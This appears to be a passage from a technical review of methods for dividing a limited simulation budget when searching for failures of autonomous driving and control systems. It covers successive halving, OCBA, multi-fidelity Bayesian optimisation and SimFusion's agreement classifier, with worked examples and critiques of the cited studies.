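$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{T}{H\log K}\right)$$

on some problems, whatever the method. H measures how hard the candidates are to tell apart, and it grows with the inverse square of the gaps between them. Halving the gaps therefore means about four times as many runs for the same reliability. The same paper describes successive halving as almost optimal. That guarantee concerns how fast errors fall as the budget grows, so it offers limited comfort to someone with 64 runs.

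Giving every remaining scenario the same number of runs wastes runs when some scenarios have noisier scores than others. A pass-or-fail result multiplied by the scenario's likelihood w has standard deviation w√(θ(1 − θ)), where θ is the share of runs that fail, so among scenarios with the same θ, the likelier ones have noisier scores. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) keeps the rounds of successive halving but gives noisier scenarios more of the runs in each round.

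Testers should not use the results from dropped scenarios to estimate their failure rates. Suppose a scenario fails half the time, and testers run it once, drop it if it passes, and run it once more if it fails. They record a failure rate of zero half the time, and otherwise 50% or 100%, which average 75%. The overall average is 37.5%, well below the true 50%, because a pass on the first run ends the testing, while a failure leads to a second run that can offset it. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that successive halving biases averages downwards in this way, including those of the candidates it eliminates. If a dropped scenario matters for a safety argument, it needs a fresh set of runs.

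### Optimal computing budget allocation

Instead of dropping candidates in fixed rounds, testers can calculate how many runs each one deserves. Chen, Lin and Yücesan (2000), in *Simulation Budget Allocation for Further Enhancing the Efficiency of Ordinal Optimization*, introduced the standard formula for this, known as optimal computing budget allocation or OCBA. It maximises an approximation to the probability of selecting the best candidate. Let b be the candidate with the highest average so far, dᵢ the gap between its average and that of candidate i, and σᵢ the standard deviation of a single run of candidate i. The numbers of runs N should satisfy

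$$\frac{N_i}{N_j}=\left(\frac{\sigma_i/d_i}{\sigma_j/d_j}\right)^{2}\quad (i,j\neq b),\qquad N_b=\sigma_b\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq b}\frac{N_i^{2}}{\sigma_i^{2}}}$$

A candidate gets more runs if it is noisy or close to the leader. The leader usually gets the most, because every comparison involves it. Here is how 64 runs would divide among three scenarios if the testers knew the true values:

| w | θ | Score w·θ | Standard deviation | Runs |
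|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 44 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 1 |

The third scenario scores nearly as high as the second but gets one run instead of 19, because its score hardly varies. It actually needs no runs, because even if it failed every time, its score would only equal its likelihood, 0.2, which is below the leader's 0.30. Once testers have run the leader enough times to trust its w·θ, they can discard any candidate whose w is lower than that.

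In practice, testers don't know the averages or standard deviations, so they run each candidate a few times, put the estimates into the formula, assign a small batch of runs and recalculate. *Analyzing and provably improving fixed budget ranking and selection algorithms* (2018) constructs cases in which an unlucky initial sample makes this procedure keep sampling the wrong candidate until the budget runs out. If results are pass-or-fail, a scenario that fails in 30% of repeats passes two initial runs 49% of the time. Its estimated failure rate and standard deviation are then both zero, so the formula allots it no further runs.

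A simple precaution is to add one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each scenario's record before estimating its failure rate. After two passes, the estimate is 25% instead of zero, so the scenario can still receive more runs. A larger initial sample also helps, but it leaves fewer runs to allocate afterwards.

The formula is an approximation even when the estimates are good. *Series Expansion of Probability of Correct Selection for Improved Finite Budget Allocation* (2024) notes that it is accurate when the best candidate receives far more runs than each of the others. In the table, the leader gets only 2.3 times as many as the runner-up, so the allocation is still a sensible guide, but we have little reason to follow it exactly.

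### Using the cheap simulator again

The methods so far use the cheap simulator only before the expensive runs start. In multi-fidelity best-arm identification, testers can return to it at any point. *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each simulator m has a known cost λₘ per run and a known bias bound ζₘ, meaning that every candidate's true average in simulator m is within ζₘ of its true average in the most accurate simulator.

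After n runs of a candidate in simulator m, with observed average μ̂, its true high-fidelity average should lie between

$$\hat\mu-\zeta_m-\beta\quad\text{and}\quad\hat\mu+\zeta_m+\beta$$

where β is an allowance for random variation that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. More runs in the cheap simulator reduce β but leave ζ unchanged. Each candidate therefore has one interval from each simulator, and Wang and colleagues use the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

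If the intervals are correct, a candidate whose upper limit falls below the leader's lower limit cannot be the best and needs no more runs. At each step, Wang and colleagues run the current leader and its strongest challenger, choosing a simulator for each. They stop when the leader's lower limit exceeds the challenger's upper limit. This stopping rule serves the same purpose for random outcomes as the certificate does for a repeatable simulator, but its result holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

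They choose the simulator that can show the largest gap in failure rates relative to the square root of its running time. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely to occur. The leader fails in 60% of accurate runs, and the challenger fails in 20% of runs in either simulator. The accurate simulator can show the full gap of 40 percentage points. If the bias bound is 30 points, the faster simulator can show only that the challenger fails in at most 50% of accurate runs, which leaves a usable gap of 10 points. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the faster simulator needs about 16 times as many runs and saves computing time only if it is more than 16 times faster. The driving simulators that Sorokin and colleagues timed were at most about 4 times faster, so with these numbers the accurate one would be the better choice. With a bias bound of 40 points or more,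 the faster simulator could never eliminate the challenger.

The bias bound is hard to justify in safety testing because it has to hold for every candidate, including those the low-fidelity simulator gets badly wrong. If that simulator cannot reproduce a perception failure, its failure rate may be 0% when the high-fidelity rate is 100%. The only valid bound is then 1, which makes the low-fidelity runs uninformative. Testers who assume a bound of 0.3 instead can wrongly eliminate this scenario with apparent confidence.

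Poiani, Degenne and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification*, worked out the least computing that any method needs under the same assumptions about cost and bias. For two candidates and one simulator, with normally distributed outcomes whose standard deviation is 1, the expected number of runs is at least

$$\frac{8}{\Delta^{2}}\,\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\alpha}$$

where Δ is the gap between the averages and α the permitted chance of error. If the gap is half a standard deviation and α is 5%, this comes to 68 runs. The successive halving schedule above used only 64 runs for 16 candidates. It always names a winner, but when the leading candidates are close it cannot offer anything like 95% confidence in the choice. The multi-fidelity methods keep the confidence fixed and let the number of runs vary, so a tester with a hard limit may run out before they stop.

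Poiani and colleagues also found that with two candidates, the strategy that uses the least computing almost always runs a single simulator for each candidate rather than a mixture. They have no simple way to calculate which simulator that is, and the rules in earlier work, including the one Wang and colleagues use, can pick the wrong simulator. The algorithm Poiani and colleagues propose adjusts the division of computing as results arrive, and the total computing it uses approaches the theoretical minimum as the permitted error goes to zero. Unlike Wang and colleagues' method, it doesn't need prior estimates of the top two averages.

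### Trusting the order but not the score

A low-fidelity simulator can get every score wrong and still rank the candidates roughly correctly. Multi-fidelity optimisation with ordinal transformation and optimal sampling (*MO2TOS*; Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) builds on this idea and needs no bound on the simulator's bias. An earlier conference paper, *Efficient Multi-Fidelity Simulation Optimization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), describes the procedure.

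The first step is to run every candidate in the fast simulator and rank them by score. The next is to divide the ranking into groups of equal size, run a few randomly chosen members of each group in the accurate simulator, and use the OCBA formula, with each group's average and standard deviation, to decide which groups to sample further. Because the ranking tends to put similar candidates together, the groups vary less internally and differ more from one another than groups formed at random. Using the formula can therefore shift runs to the promising groups sooner.

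Xu and colleagues advise against the simpler option of using every accurate run on the top group, because nobody knows in advance how misleading the ranking is. A few runs in each of the lower groups check the ranking, and the formula moves more runs to those groups if their results are better than expected.

One test of MO2TOS used a simulated semiconductor factory with 37 machines to divide among five work stations, which can be done in 780 ways. The accurate model simulated the flow of jobs, and the fast one used standard queueing formulas. With ten groups of 78 options, MO2TOS took about 65 accurate runs to reach an average production time of 2,450. OCBA took about 75 when the groups ignored the fast model's scores. MO2TOS therefore needed 13% fewer runs, in a case where the fast model ranked the options very well. MO2TOS also needed fewer runs on an artificial function whose peaks the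 fast version put in the wrong places. Both tests treated the accurate result as free of noise.

Li, Liu and colleagues point out that research of this type assumes low-fidelity runs take almost no computing time. That assumption holds for queueing formulas but not for the low-fidelity driving simulators described earlier.

In a failure search, testers can also use the groups to estimate q. If they rank scenarios by the quick safety score and sample each group at random, the share of accurate runs that fail is an estimate of q for the rest of that group. They can then apply the one-step rule to individual scenarios, using each one's own w. This also avoids a problem with the original method, in which OCBA looks for the group with the best average, even though that group may not contain the best candidate. Testers have to do the random runs first or account for how they chose the later ones.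 If they run only the most likely scenarios in a group, and those are ordinary situations that the car handles well, they will underestimate q for the others.

### A comparison of 16 policies

In *Fidelity Regret*, Flynn (2026) compared 16 ways of dividing a simulation budget, though for designing genetic circuits rather than testing safety. The task is to choose a combination of genetic components that scores well on a computationally intensive reference model, with help from a model that needs much less computation. Flynn calculated the reference score of all 21,362 designs in the study, so the highest-scoring design was known. The reference models draw on laboratory measurements of single components, but nobody built the complete circuits.

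The policies included successive halving, four adaptive multi-fidelity methods, one policy that used only the low-fidelity model and one that used only the reference model. Flynn tested them on many combinations of component library, circuit type, reference model and budget. Successive halving did significantly better than the low-fidelity model alone in 990 of 1,152 comparisons (86%). The four adaptive methods did so in 1,847 of 2,304 comparisons (80%).

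These percentages count improvements over a weak baseline, so they don't directly compare the methods with each other. In Flynn's other comparison, which is more direct, the best adaptive method and the best simple policy differed by at most 0.106 with a budget of at least 128 reference runs, on a scale where 0 is the best design and 1 the worst. They did not differ in five of the nine combinations of library and reference model. The best simple policy at those budgets was one of three other than successive halving: using the reference model throughout, switching from the faster model to the reference model partway, or learning a correction to the faster model's scores.

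Four of the policies estimated the low-fidelity model's bias as they ran, but their estimates correlated only weakly with how much the model actually misled the search (between −0.29 and 0.29). Each correlation rests on only 16 to 20 cases, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Flynn also had to reimplement the four adaptive methods from their published descriptions, one of them only approximately, so the original programs might do better.

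A non-adaptive rule also did well. It spends 34% of the budget running the low-fidelity model's top designs in the reference model, then picks the one with the best reference score. On average, its result fell 0.016 short of the best result from any policy, compared with 0.034 for using the reference model alone and 0.305 for using the low-fidelity model alone. It beat using the reference model alone in 161 cases, tied in 37 and lost in 162, so its better average comes from avoiding large losses rather than winning more often.

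This is a reason for safety testers to include a simple rule in any trial of an adaptive one. The figures may not carry over to their work. Almost every circuit design has a distinct score, which helps guide the search, whereas most driving scenarios simply pass. Flynn's low-fidelity and reference models also often measured different properties, such as a circuit's output and its burden on the cell's growth. Depending on the scenario, that mismatch is larger or smaller than the one caused by leaving perception out of a driving simulator. The 34% share comes from the same data that Flynn used to evaluate it, so a testing team would have to find its own share using scenarios it has already run in both simulators.

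## Statistical models that choose the scenario and the simulator together

A surrogate model can update the failure chances in the one-step rule after every run. It can also combine results from two simulators, so testers can return to the faster one whenever that is the better use of computing time. This loop of fitting a model to past runs, using it to choose the next run, and refitting it is called Bayesian optimisation. The model is usually a Gaussian process.

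### Predicting one run from another

A Gaussian process needs the scenarios already run, their scores, and two assumptions. The first is a prior mean, m, the score the testers would guess before any runs. The second is a kernel, a formula for how strongly the scores of any two scenarios go together. Moss and colleagues use

$$k(x,x')=s^{2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|x-x'|}{\ell}\right)$$

where s is the standard deviation of a score before any runs and ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. The model treats the scores of any set of scenarios as jointly normal, so it gives a mean and a standard deviation for every scenario that nobody has run.

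After a single run with score y in a repeatable simulator, the prediction for a scenario whose correlation with it is c is

$$\text{mean}=m+c\,(y-m),\qquad \text{standard deviation}=s\sqrt{1-c^{2}}$$

Suppose the testers expect a gap of 4 m between the car and the pedestrian, with a standard deviation of 2 m, and set ℓ to 0.5 m/s of walking speed. One accurate run then gives a gap of 2 m.

| Scenario | Predicted gap | Standard deviation | Chance of a gap under 1 m |
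|---|---|---|---|
| Any, before the run | 4.0 m | 2.0 m | 7% |
| The one just run | 2.0 m | 0 | 0% |
| Speed differs by 0.11 m/s (c = 0.8) | 2.4 m | 1.2 m | 12% |
| Speed differs by 1.15 m/s (c = 0.1) | 3.8 m | 2.0 m | 8% |

Although the run passed, it raised the estimated probability of failure in the neighboring scenario from 7% to 12% because the gap was narrower than expected. The last column gives the value of q used in the one-step rule.

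With n runs, the predicted mean becomes

$$\mu(x')=m+k(x',X)\,K^{-1}(y-m)$$

where K is the n × n table of covariances between the runs, k(x′, X) lists the covariances between the new scenario and each run, and y lists the scores. The inverse prevents double counting: two runs of nearly the same scenario carry nearly the same information.

### Adding the cheap simulator

Poloczek, Wang and Frazier (2016), in *Multi-Information Source Optimization*, model a cheap result as the accurate result plus an error:

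$$f_{\text{cheap}}(x)=f(x)+\delta(x)$$

The terms f and δ are independent Gaussian processes, and δ has mean zero unless the testers know the direction of the cheap simulator's bias. The covariance between two cheap runs is the sum of the two kernels. The covariance between a cheap run and an accurate one is the kernel of f alone, because the accurate score f is the only term they share.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the error. A cheap run with score y then changes the prediction for the accurate run of the same scenario to

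$$m+\frac{s^{2}}{s^{2}+\tau^{2}}\,(y-m)$$

Suppose a cheap run ends with the car touching the pedestrian, a gap of 0 m. With the same prior as before:

| Error τ | Weight on the cheap result | Predicted accurate gap | Standard deviation | Failure chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.94 | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 94% |
| 2 m | 0.50 | 2.0 m | 1.4 m | 24% |
| 4 m | 0.20 | 3.2 m | 1.8 m | 11% |

The cheap run shifts the prediction by 3.8 m when the error is small and by 0.8 m when it is large.

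Unlike ordinary noise, the error δ is similar in neighbouring scenarios, so testers can learn it. Suppose τ = 2 m and the testers also run the scenario in the high-fidelity simulator, which gives a gap of 3 m. The low-fidelity result was therefore 3 m too low. They then try a neighbouring scenario, with a correlation of 0.8 for both the score and the error, and the low-fidelity simulator again reports 0 m. The model predicts a high-fidelity gap of 2.8 m and a failure chance of 2%, instead of 24%. The single high-fidelity run has exposed one spurious failure and lowered the priority of similar ones nearby.

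Testers have to estimate τ from scenarios they have run in both simulators. *Constrained Bayesian Optimisation with Multiple Information Sources* (2026) uses the average squared difference between paired runs as a starting guess. With only a handful of pairs, this estimate can be badly wrong, and every later prediction depends on it.

### Choosing a scenario and a simulator

Once the model covers both simulators, an acquisition function can rank every combination of scenario and simulator. *Virtual vs. Real* (Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) did this to tune a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, combining simulations with physical experiments. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) applied the idea to finding failures, using a five-step procedure.

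1. Run an initial set of scenarios in the simulators and record a safety score for each. A negative score is a failure.
2. Fit a joint Gaussian process. Here the accurate score equals a constant η times the cheap score, plus a separate gap process. The constant lets the cheap simulator exaggerate or understate every score by the same factor.
3. For each scenario and simulator, calculate how much a run would be expected to reveal about x\*, the scenario with the lowest accurate score.
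4. Divide that figure by the cost of a run in that simulator, and run the combination with the highest result.
5. Add the new score to the data, refit, and go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Step 3 is called entropy search. Entropy, H, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible locations of x\*. If four scenarios are equally plausible, it is 2 bits, and if two are, it is 1 bit. The acquisition function for simulator i is the expected fall in entropy,

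$$\alpha_i(x)=H\big(P(x^{*})\big)-\mathbb{E}\big[H\big(P(x^{*}\mid\text{result of running }x\text{ in }i)\big)\big]$$

and the testers choose the x and i that maximise αᵢ(x)/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the cost.

Suppose an accurate run takes 5 units of computing time and would give 1 bit of information on average, while a fast, less accurate run takes 1 unit and would give 0.3 bits. The fast run is the better choice at first because it gives 0.3 bits per unit, compared with 0.2 for the accurate run. After several fast runs in the same area, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the gap process, which fast runs alone do little to reduce. If another fast run would then give only 0.1 bits and an accurate run would still give 1 bit, the accurate run is the better choice. The time to switch therefore depends on these estimates rather than on a fixed schedule.

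### The 2022 and 2024 experiments

The 2022 experiments used three small control problems from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection: the cart and pole, a car climbing a hill, and a lunar lander. Shahrooei and colleagues made each less accurate simulator from the accurate one, either by adding random noise to its state or by rounding the state to two decimal places. They assumed that a run of the altered simulator took a fifth as long. Neither change would make a simulation nearly five times faster, so the experiments tested the switching rule but did not measure a real saving in time.

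Across the three problems, the method used 10% to 24% fewer accurate runs on average. On the first two, it matched the lowest score found by ordinary Bayesian optimisation. On the lunar lander, ordinary Bayesian optimisation did better, with an average lowest score of −0.55. The method averaged −0.49 when the cheap simulator rounded the state and −0.36 when it added noise.

In *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) replaced the assumed costs with measured ones and added highway, merge and roundabout driving tasks. They also made the simulators differ more substantially, for example by leaving wind out of a lunar lander simulator, and tried a third simulator of intermediate fidelity. In some tasks, the simulators differ in more than fidelity. The low-fidelity merge simulator adds sensor noise but also has gentler drivers, so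 it tests the system in different traffic.

The cost per confirmed failure fell by 3% to 70% compared with Bayesian optimisation on the accurate simulator alone, depending on the task and the number of simulators. Shahrooei and colleagues set the cost ratio by multiplying how much faster the less accurate simulator ran by how similar its trajectories were to the accurate ones, so these percentages are not savings in computing time. For example, a simulator that is 10 times faster with a similarity of 0.8 is assigned one-eighth of the accurate simulator's cost. This penalises inaccuracy twice, because the gap process already discounts an inaccurate simulator.

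For the same number of runs, the accurate simulator alone found more real failures than the two-simulator method in four of the five tasks. This is expected, since only 8% to 27% of the two-simulator method's runs used the accurate simulator. The method is worth using when the less accurate simulator is fast enough to make up for the failures each of its runs misses.

### MFBO-Drive

The driving simulators in those experiments were simple. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test in MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator, that varied only how often the simulator updates the world. The paper's method, MFBO-Drive, can use 10, 20, 30 or 60 updates per second. The computation needed rises in proportion, so a run at 60 updates per second needs six times as much as a run at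 10.

MFBO-Drive first chooses a scenario, using the score predicted at 60 updates per second plus an allowance for uncertainty. It then chooses the lowest update rate whose predicted score is close enough to the score predicted at 60. In early trials, the method ran too many low-rate simulations and converged too early on misleading results, so Osikowicz and colleagues made at least a tenth of the runs use the highest rate.

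The score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect drive, and combines the share of the route completed, the share of time spent in the correct lane, and penalties for collisions. To find the worst score in advance, they generated 100,000 scenarios and ran every one at the highest rate. Each search then had a budget equivalent to 100 accurate runs to get as close as possible to that score. They repeated every search 50 times.

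MFBO-Drive did 16.8% better than Bayesian optimisation using only the highest rate, and 36.7% better than random search. These figures are based on the area under a curve of how far each search was from the worst score as it used its budget. A search therefore does better by reaching bad scores early, and the number of failures it finds is not counted. After a sixth of the budget, a run of MFBO-Drive had a 68% chance of being ahead of a run of the single-rate method. After a third of the budget the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at the end there was practically none.

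Part of the early lead comes from the opening phase, in which both methods choose scenarios at random. MFBO-Drive also picks the update rate at random, so the same budget allows about 20 scenarios instead of 10. That lead might still be valuable to a team that can do only a few dozen accurate runs, but a team that can do a hundred has little reason to add the second fidelity, at least when an accurate run uses six times as much of the budget as a low-fidelity one.

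### The worst score is a different target

Shahrooei and colleagues look for the lowest safety score and Osikowicz and colleagues for the lowest driving score. Neither search uses p(x). Take three scenarios with these predictions from a surrogate model, where a gap under 1 m is a failure:

| Pedestrian | Relative likelihood w | Predicted gap | Standard deviation | Failure chance q | Mean minus one standard deviation | w·q |
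|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1 | 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 16% | 1.0 m | 0.16 |
| Jogging | 0.1 | 1.2 m | 0.5 m | 34% | 0.7 m | 0.034 |
| Sprinting | 0.001 | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 99% | 0.0 m | 0.001 |

A search for the worst score favours the lowest plausible gap, so it runs the sprinter scenario. The one-step rule runs the walker scenario, whose expected gain is about 160 times that of the sprinter scenario.

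Even with more runs, a perfect search for the worst score can finish without ever running the most likely failure. Suppose the sprinter fails with a gap of 0.2 m. The search then looks for a gap below 0.2 m, which the walker has only a 4% chance of producing. A walker who fails with a gap of 0.8 m would be a thousand times as likely to occur as the sprinter, but would not count as an improvement.

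The same loop can search for the most likely failure if its target is changed. In entropy search, x\* could stand for the most likely failing scenario instead of the lowest-scoring one. A simpler change is to use the model's predicted probability of failure as q in the one-step rule. Neither Shahrooei and colleagues nor Osikowicz and colleagues tried this. Sinha and colleagues combine likelihood with several simulators, but they use importance sampling.

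Multiplying an acquisition function by a probability does not ensure that the search favours likely failures, because the probability may describe something other than how likely a scenario is to occur. In their 2024 experiments, Shahrooei and colleagues included πBO, which weights the search by an expert's belief about where the optimum lies. They gave it a belief that favoured the edges of the permitted ranges, where the worst scores often are. For many systems, scenarios at the edges are also the least likely to occur.

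### Putting likelihood into the search

Bayesian safety validation, the method of Moss and colleagues, weights its choices by p(x). It uses one simulator and expects only a pass or a fail. The Gaussian process predicts a number that can take any value, and a logistic function converts it into a failure estimate f̂(x) between 0 and 1, with uncertainty σ̂(x). Each round t consists of three runs, one from each of these rules:

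- **Exploration** runs the scenario with the largest σ̂(x)·p(x)^(1/αt), which is both uncertain and likely.
- **Boundary refinement** runs the scenario with the largest [f̂(1 − f̂) + 0.1σ̂]·p(x)^(1/αt). The product f̂(1 − f̂) peaks at f̂ = 0.5, where predicted passes turn into predicted failures.
- **Failure sampling** draws a scenario from p(x), restricted to the region where an upper estimate of f̂ reaches 0.5.

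The exponent 1/αt makes likelihood matter less as the search goes on. With α = 1, a scenario that is a million times as likely as another gets a millionfold advantage in the first round, a fourfold one in the tenth and a 1.6-fold one in the thirtieth. This suits a search that must eventually map every failure. It is a drawback when the goal is to find the most likely failure, because late exploration goes increasingly to scenarios too unlikely to be that failure. Failure sampling does not reduce the weight on p(x) over time, but it can also draw scenarios less likely than a failure already confirmed, which the one-step rule would skip.

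Moss and colleagues tested the method on three artificial problems with two variables each, using 999 runs. They compared it with four designs that fix all runs in advance, such as an even grid.

| Problem | Runs that failed, best fixed design | Runs that failed, adaptive search | Gain in likelihood of the most likely failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large failure region | 34% | 59% | 3% |
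| Two squares | 5% | 48% | 29% |
| Three smooth regions | 6% | 46% | 4% |

The last column compares the adaptive search with the fixed design that found the most likely failure. The adaptive search found far more failures, but in two of the three problems its most likely failure was only slightly more likely than the fixed design's. With 999 runs and two variables, a grid already places a run near almost every combination of values.

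The benefit is clearer with a smaller budget. With 90 runs on the two squares, the three rules together found a failure with a likelihood of 0.00243, averaged over five repeats, while the best fixed design reached 0.00196 with 999 runs. When Moss and colleagues tried the rules separately, failure sampling had the highest share of failing runs, 71%, but the most likely failure it found had a likelihood of only 0.00186. Exploration alone reached 0.00029, and boundary refinement alone reached 0.00025. A search needs to look for new failure regions as well as exploit known ones, and the share of runs that fail is a poor indicator of whether it has found the most likely failure.

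The runway detector experiment varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway, using images from the X-Plane flight simulator. The detector failed in 571 of 999 runs, while random testing would have produced about six failures at the estimated failure rate of 0.58%. The search also returned a most likely failure, but the true one is unknown, so the experiment can't confirm that the search found it. The result also depends on the assumed operating distribution, which gave the approach angle a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. Moss and colleagues recommend learning this distribution from flight data.

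### Too many variables

A Gaussian process predicts a scenario's outcome mainly from runs of similar scenarios, and when scenarios have many variables, few are similar enough to help. If two scenarios differ by a tenth of ℓ in every variable, the kernel above gives them a correlation of 0.87 with two variables, but only 0.12 with the 461 that Osikowicz and colleagues use to describe a scenario. With that many variables, a run therefore provides almost no information about a scenario that differs only slightly in each one. A larger ℓ restores the correlation, but it also obscures the effects of the few variables that matter.

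Osikowicz and colleagues found that their Gaussian process predicted very poorly, for this reason or a related one. They scored models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The Gaussian process scored −20.7. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.83, and MFBO-Drive uses that instead. These scores are not a clear comparison of the two methods, because every model was left at its default settings. Each scenario also appeared in the data four times, once per update rate. If the random split divided those four runs between the training and test data, the forest could have scored well because it was tested on scenarios it had been trained on.

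Nine variables were enough to make Shahrooei and colleagues doubt the accuracy of their model on the highway and merge tasks. On the highway task, a method that fits its model only within a small region around the best result so far needed less simulation effort than their three-simulator version.

The model's computing time also grows with the cube of the total number of runs, fast and slow. This hardly matters for 100 slow runs, but going from 100 runs to 10,000 multiplies the computing time by a million. Testers who screen thousands of scenarios have to leave most of them out of the model or use an approximation.

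A surrogate model can find only failures that the chosen variables can describe. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that these adaptive methods take the variables as given, whereas it draws its variables from crash records.

### Sharp boundaries and pass-or-fail scores

A safety score can jump between similar scenarios, for example when the car stops 4 m short of a pedestrian it detects but hits one it doesn't. If a run gives the expected gap of 4 m, the model in the first example assigns a 0.6% chance of failure to a scenario with a correlation of 0.8, even if the car stops detecting the pedestrian somewhere between the two scenarios. The kernel affects the size of this error. Moss and colleagues chose one that allows abrupt variation, while Shahrooei and colleagues chose a very smooth one and acknowledge that their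 scores are not continuous.

With enough runs, a Gaussian process can trace a sharp edge. On the two squares, the model of Moss and colleagues classified about 98% of the area correctly after 90 runs and practically all of it after 999. The roughly 2% misclassified after 90 runs can still matter a great deal if it includes a likely scenario.

When tests return only pass or fail, the model has no information about where failures lie until it finds the first one. Until then, it can only spread the runs out, starting with likely scenarios. This phase was short in the test problems because failures covered between about 5% and 34% of the search area. If they covered a thousandth of it and were not concentrated among the likely scenarios, the search could need about a thousand runs to find the first one. A graded score from a faster, less accurate simulator would help, even if the accurate test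 returns only pass or fail.

### Errors that are not smooth

The two-simulator model can correct an error only if neighbouring scenarios share it. Suppose both simulators give a gap of 4 m for one scenario, and the low-fidelity simulator also gives 4 m for a neighbour with a correlation of 0.8. With τ = 2 m, the model predicts a gap of 4 m for the neighbour, with a standard deviation of 0.85 m and a failure chance of about 1 in 5,000. But if the laser scanner loses the pedestrian in the neighbouring scenario and the low-fidelity simulator has no laser scanner, the car hits the pedestrian. The simulators' agreement on the first scenario has made this missed failure harder to find. The one-step rule would select a scenario with a 24% failure chance instead, unless the neighbouring scenario were more than 1,000 times as likely to occur.

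Errors of this kind may be common. Osikowicz and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios at all four update rates. The scores of 92.5% of the scenarios hardly changed, and the researchers saw no pattern in the road layouts of the rest. Ten paired runs would include none of these sensitive scenarios 46% of the time, and the testers would then set τ close to zero.

*Green Machine Learning via Augmented Gaussian Processes and Multi-Information Source Optimization* (2020) describes a method that partly protects against bad low-fidelity results. It fits a separate model to each source and uses a low-fidelity result only where that source's model roughly agrees with the high-fidelity model. This excludes bad results in areas where high-fidelity runs have already revealed a disagreement, but it can't detect a disagreement where there are no high-fidelity runs.

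Testers therefore need some accurate runs that the model does not choose. The tenth that MFBO-Drive reserves doesn't quite meet this need, because it forces only the update rate and the model still picks the scenario. To find the most likely failure, it would be better to use the reserve for the audit described earlier, starting with the most probable scenarios that the model predicts are safe. Sorokin and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict whether the two simulators will agree.

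## Learning where the cheap simulator is wrong

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues use this classifier to run the cheap simulator on scenarios where they expect the two to agree, and the accurate one on all others. Two other recent methods also learn a correction during testing. One corrects a predicted score, and the other corrects a failure model built for a different system.

### How SimFusion routes a scenario

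Before the search starts, the testers run a set of scenarios in both simulators and label each one "agree" or "disagree". Sorokin and colleagues collected 592 such pairs across the braking, cut-in and lane-change tests. They drew some scenarios at random and took others from a search to better balance passes and failures.

The two runs in a pair have to use the same scenario, or the classifier will learn differences in set-up instead of fidelity. For the lane change, Sorokin and colleagues used *MultiDrive* (2025), a framework that transfers scenarios between low- and high-fidelity simulators and compares the resulting trajectories. For Autoware Mini, they checked in a pilot study that the trajectories matched.

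The classifier takes the numbers that define a scenario and returns C(x), the estimated probability that the simulators agree. For braking, a nearest-neighbour classifier worked best of the four types tested. In its simplest form, it finds the seven most similar training scenarios and returns the share on which the simulators agreed. With a threshold of 0.8, a scenario goes to the cheap simulator only if the simulators agreed on at least six of those seven.

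The Youden index, mentioned earlier as a grade for screening tests, sets the threshold. For each candidate threshold, the testers take the share of agreements that would go to the cheap simulator and subtract the share of disagreements that would also go there. With invented numbers:

| Threshold | Agreements sent to the cheap simulator | Disagreements sent there | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
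| 0.8 | 80% | 25% | 55 points |
| 0.9 | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

Here 0.8 is best, and Sorokin and colleagues also used it in all three tests. The index gives both shares equal weight, so a tester who worries more about missed failures might prefer 0.9, which requires extra runs of the accurate simulator.

The search itself is evolutionary:

1. Spread a first population of scenarios over the permitted ranges (20 for braking).
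2. Compute C(x) for each scenario. Run it in the cheap simulator if C(x) is above 0.8, and in the accurate one otherwise.
3. Score each scenario from the run it received, for example by the smallest gap to the pedestrian.
4. Keep the most dangerous scenarios. Create new ones by combining the numbers of two parents and changing some of them slightly.
5. Return to step 2 until the time runs out, which is after 3 hours for braking, 2.5 for the cut-in and 6 for the lane change.
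6. Rerun the failures from the cheap simulator in the accurate one, and count only those that fail again.

Step 4 compares scores from both simulators directly. If the cheap simulator makes a scenario look more dangerous than it is, that scenario can displace a better one and pass its parameter values on to the next generation.

### Where the simulators disagreed

The simulators agreed on 78.5% of the Autoware scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX ones. The precision and recall figures in the paper are enough to work out the rest of the breakdown:

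| Outcome | Autoware Mini | FrenetiX |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 76.8% | 60.5% |
| Both fail | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Only the cheap run fails (spurious failure) | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Only the accurate run fails (missed failure) | 5.0% | 13.4% |

The paper assigns the precision and recall figures to the two systems the other way round, but only the assignment used here reproduces its agreement rates. Sorokin and colleagues also write that missed failures were much more common than spurious ones, but their figures imply the opposite. The paper was still under review when one of its authors, Stocco (2026), listed it in a set of slides, so a later version may resolve both inconsistencies.

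The cheap simulator's result was nearly useless by itself, whichever error was more common. On FrenetiX, scenarios that passed the cheap simulator failed the accurate one more often than scenarios that failed the cheap one (18% versus 6.5%, by the figures above). Some of the scenarios came from a search, so the cheap simulator might predict failures better on a random sample.

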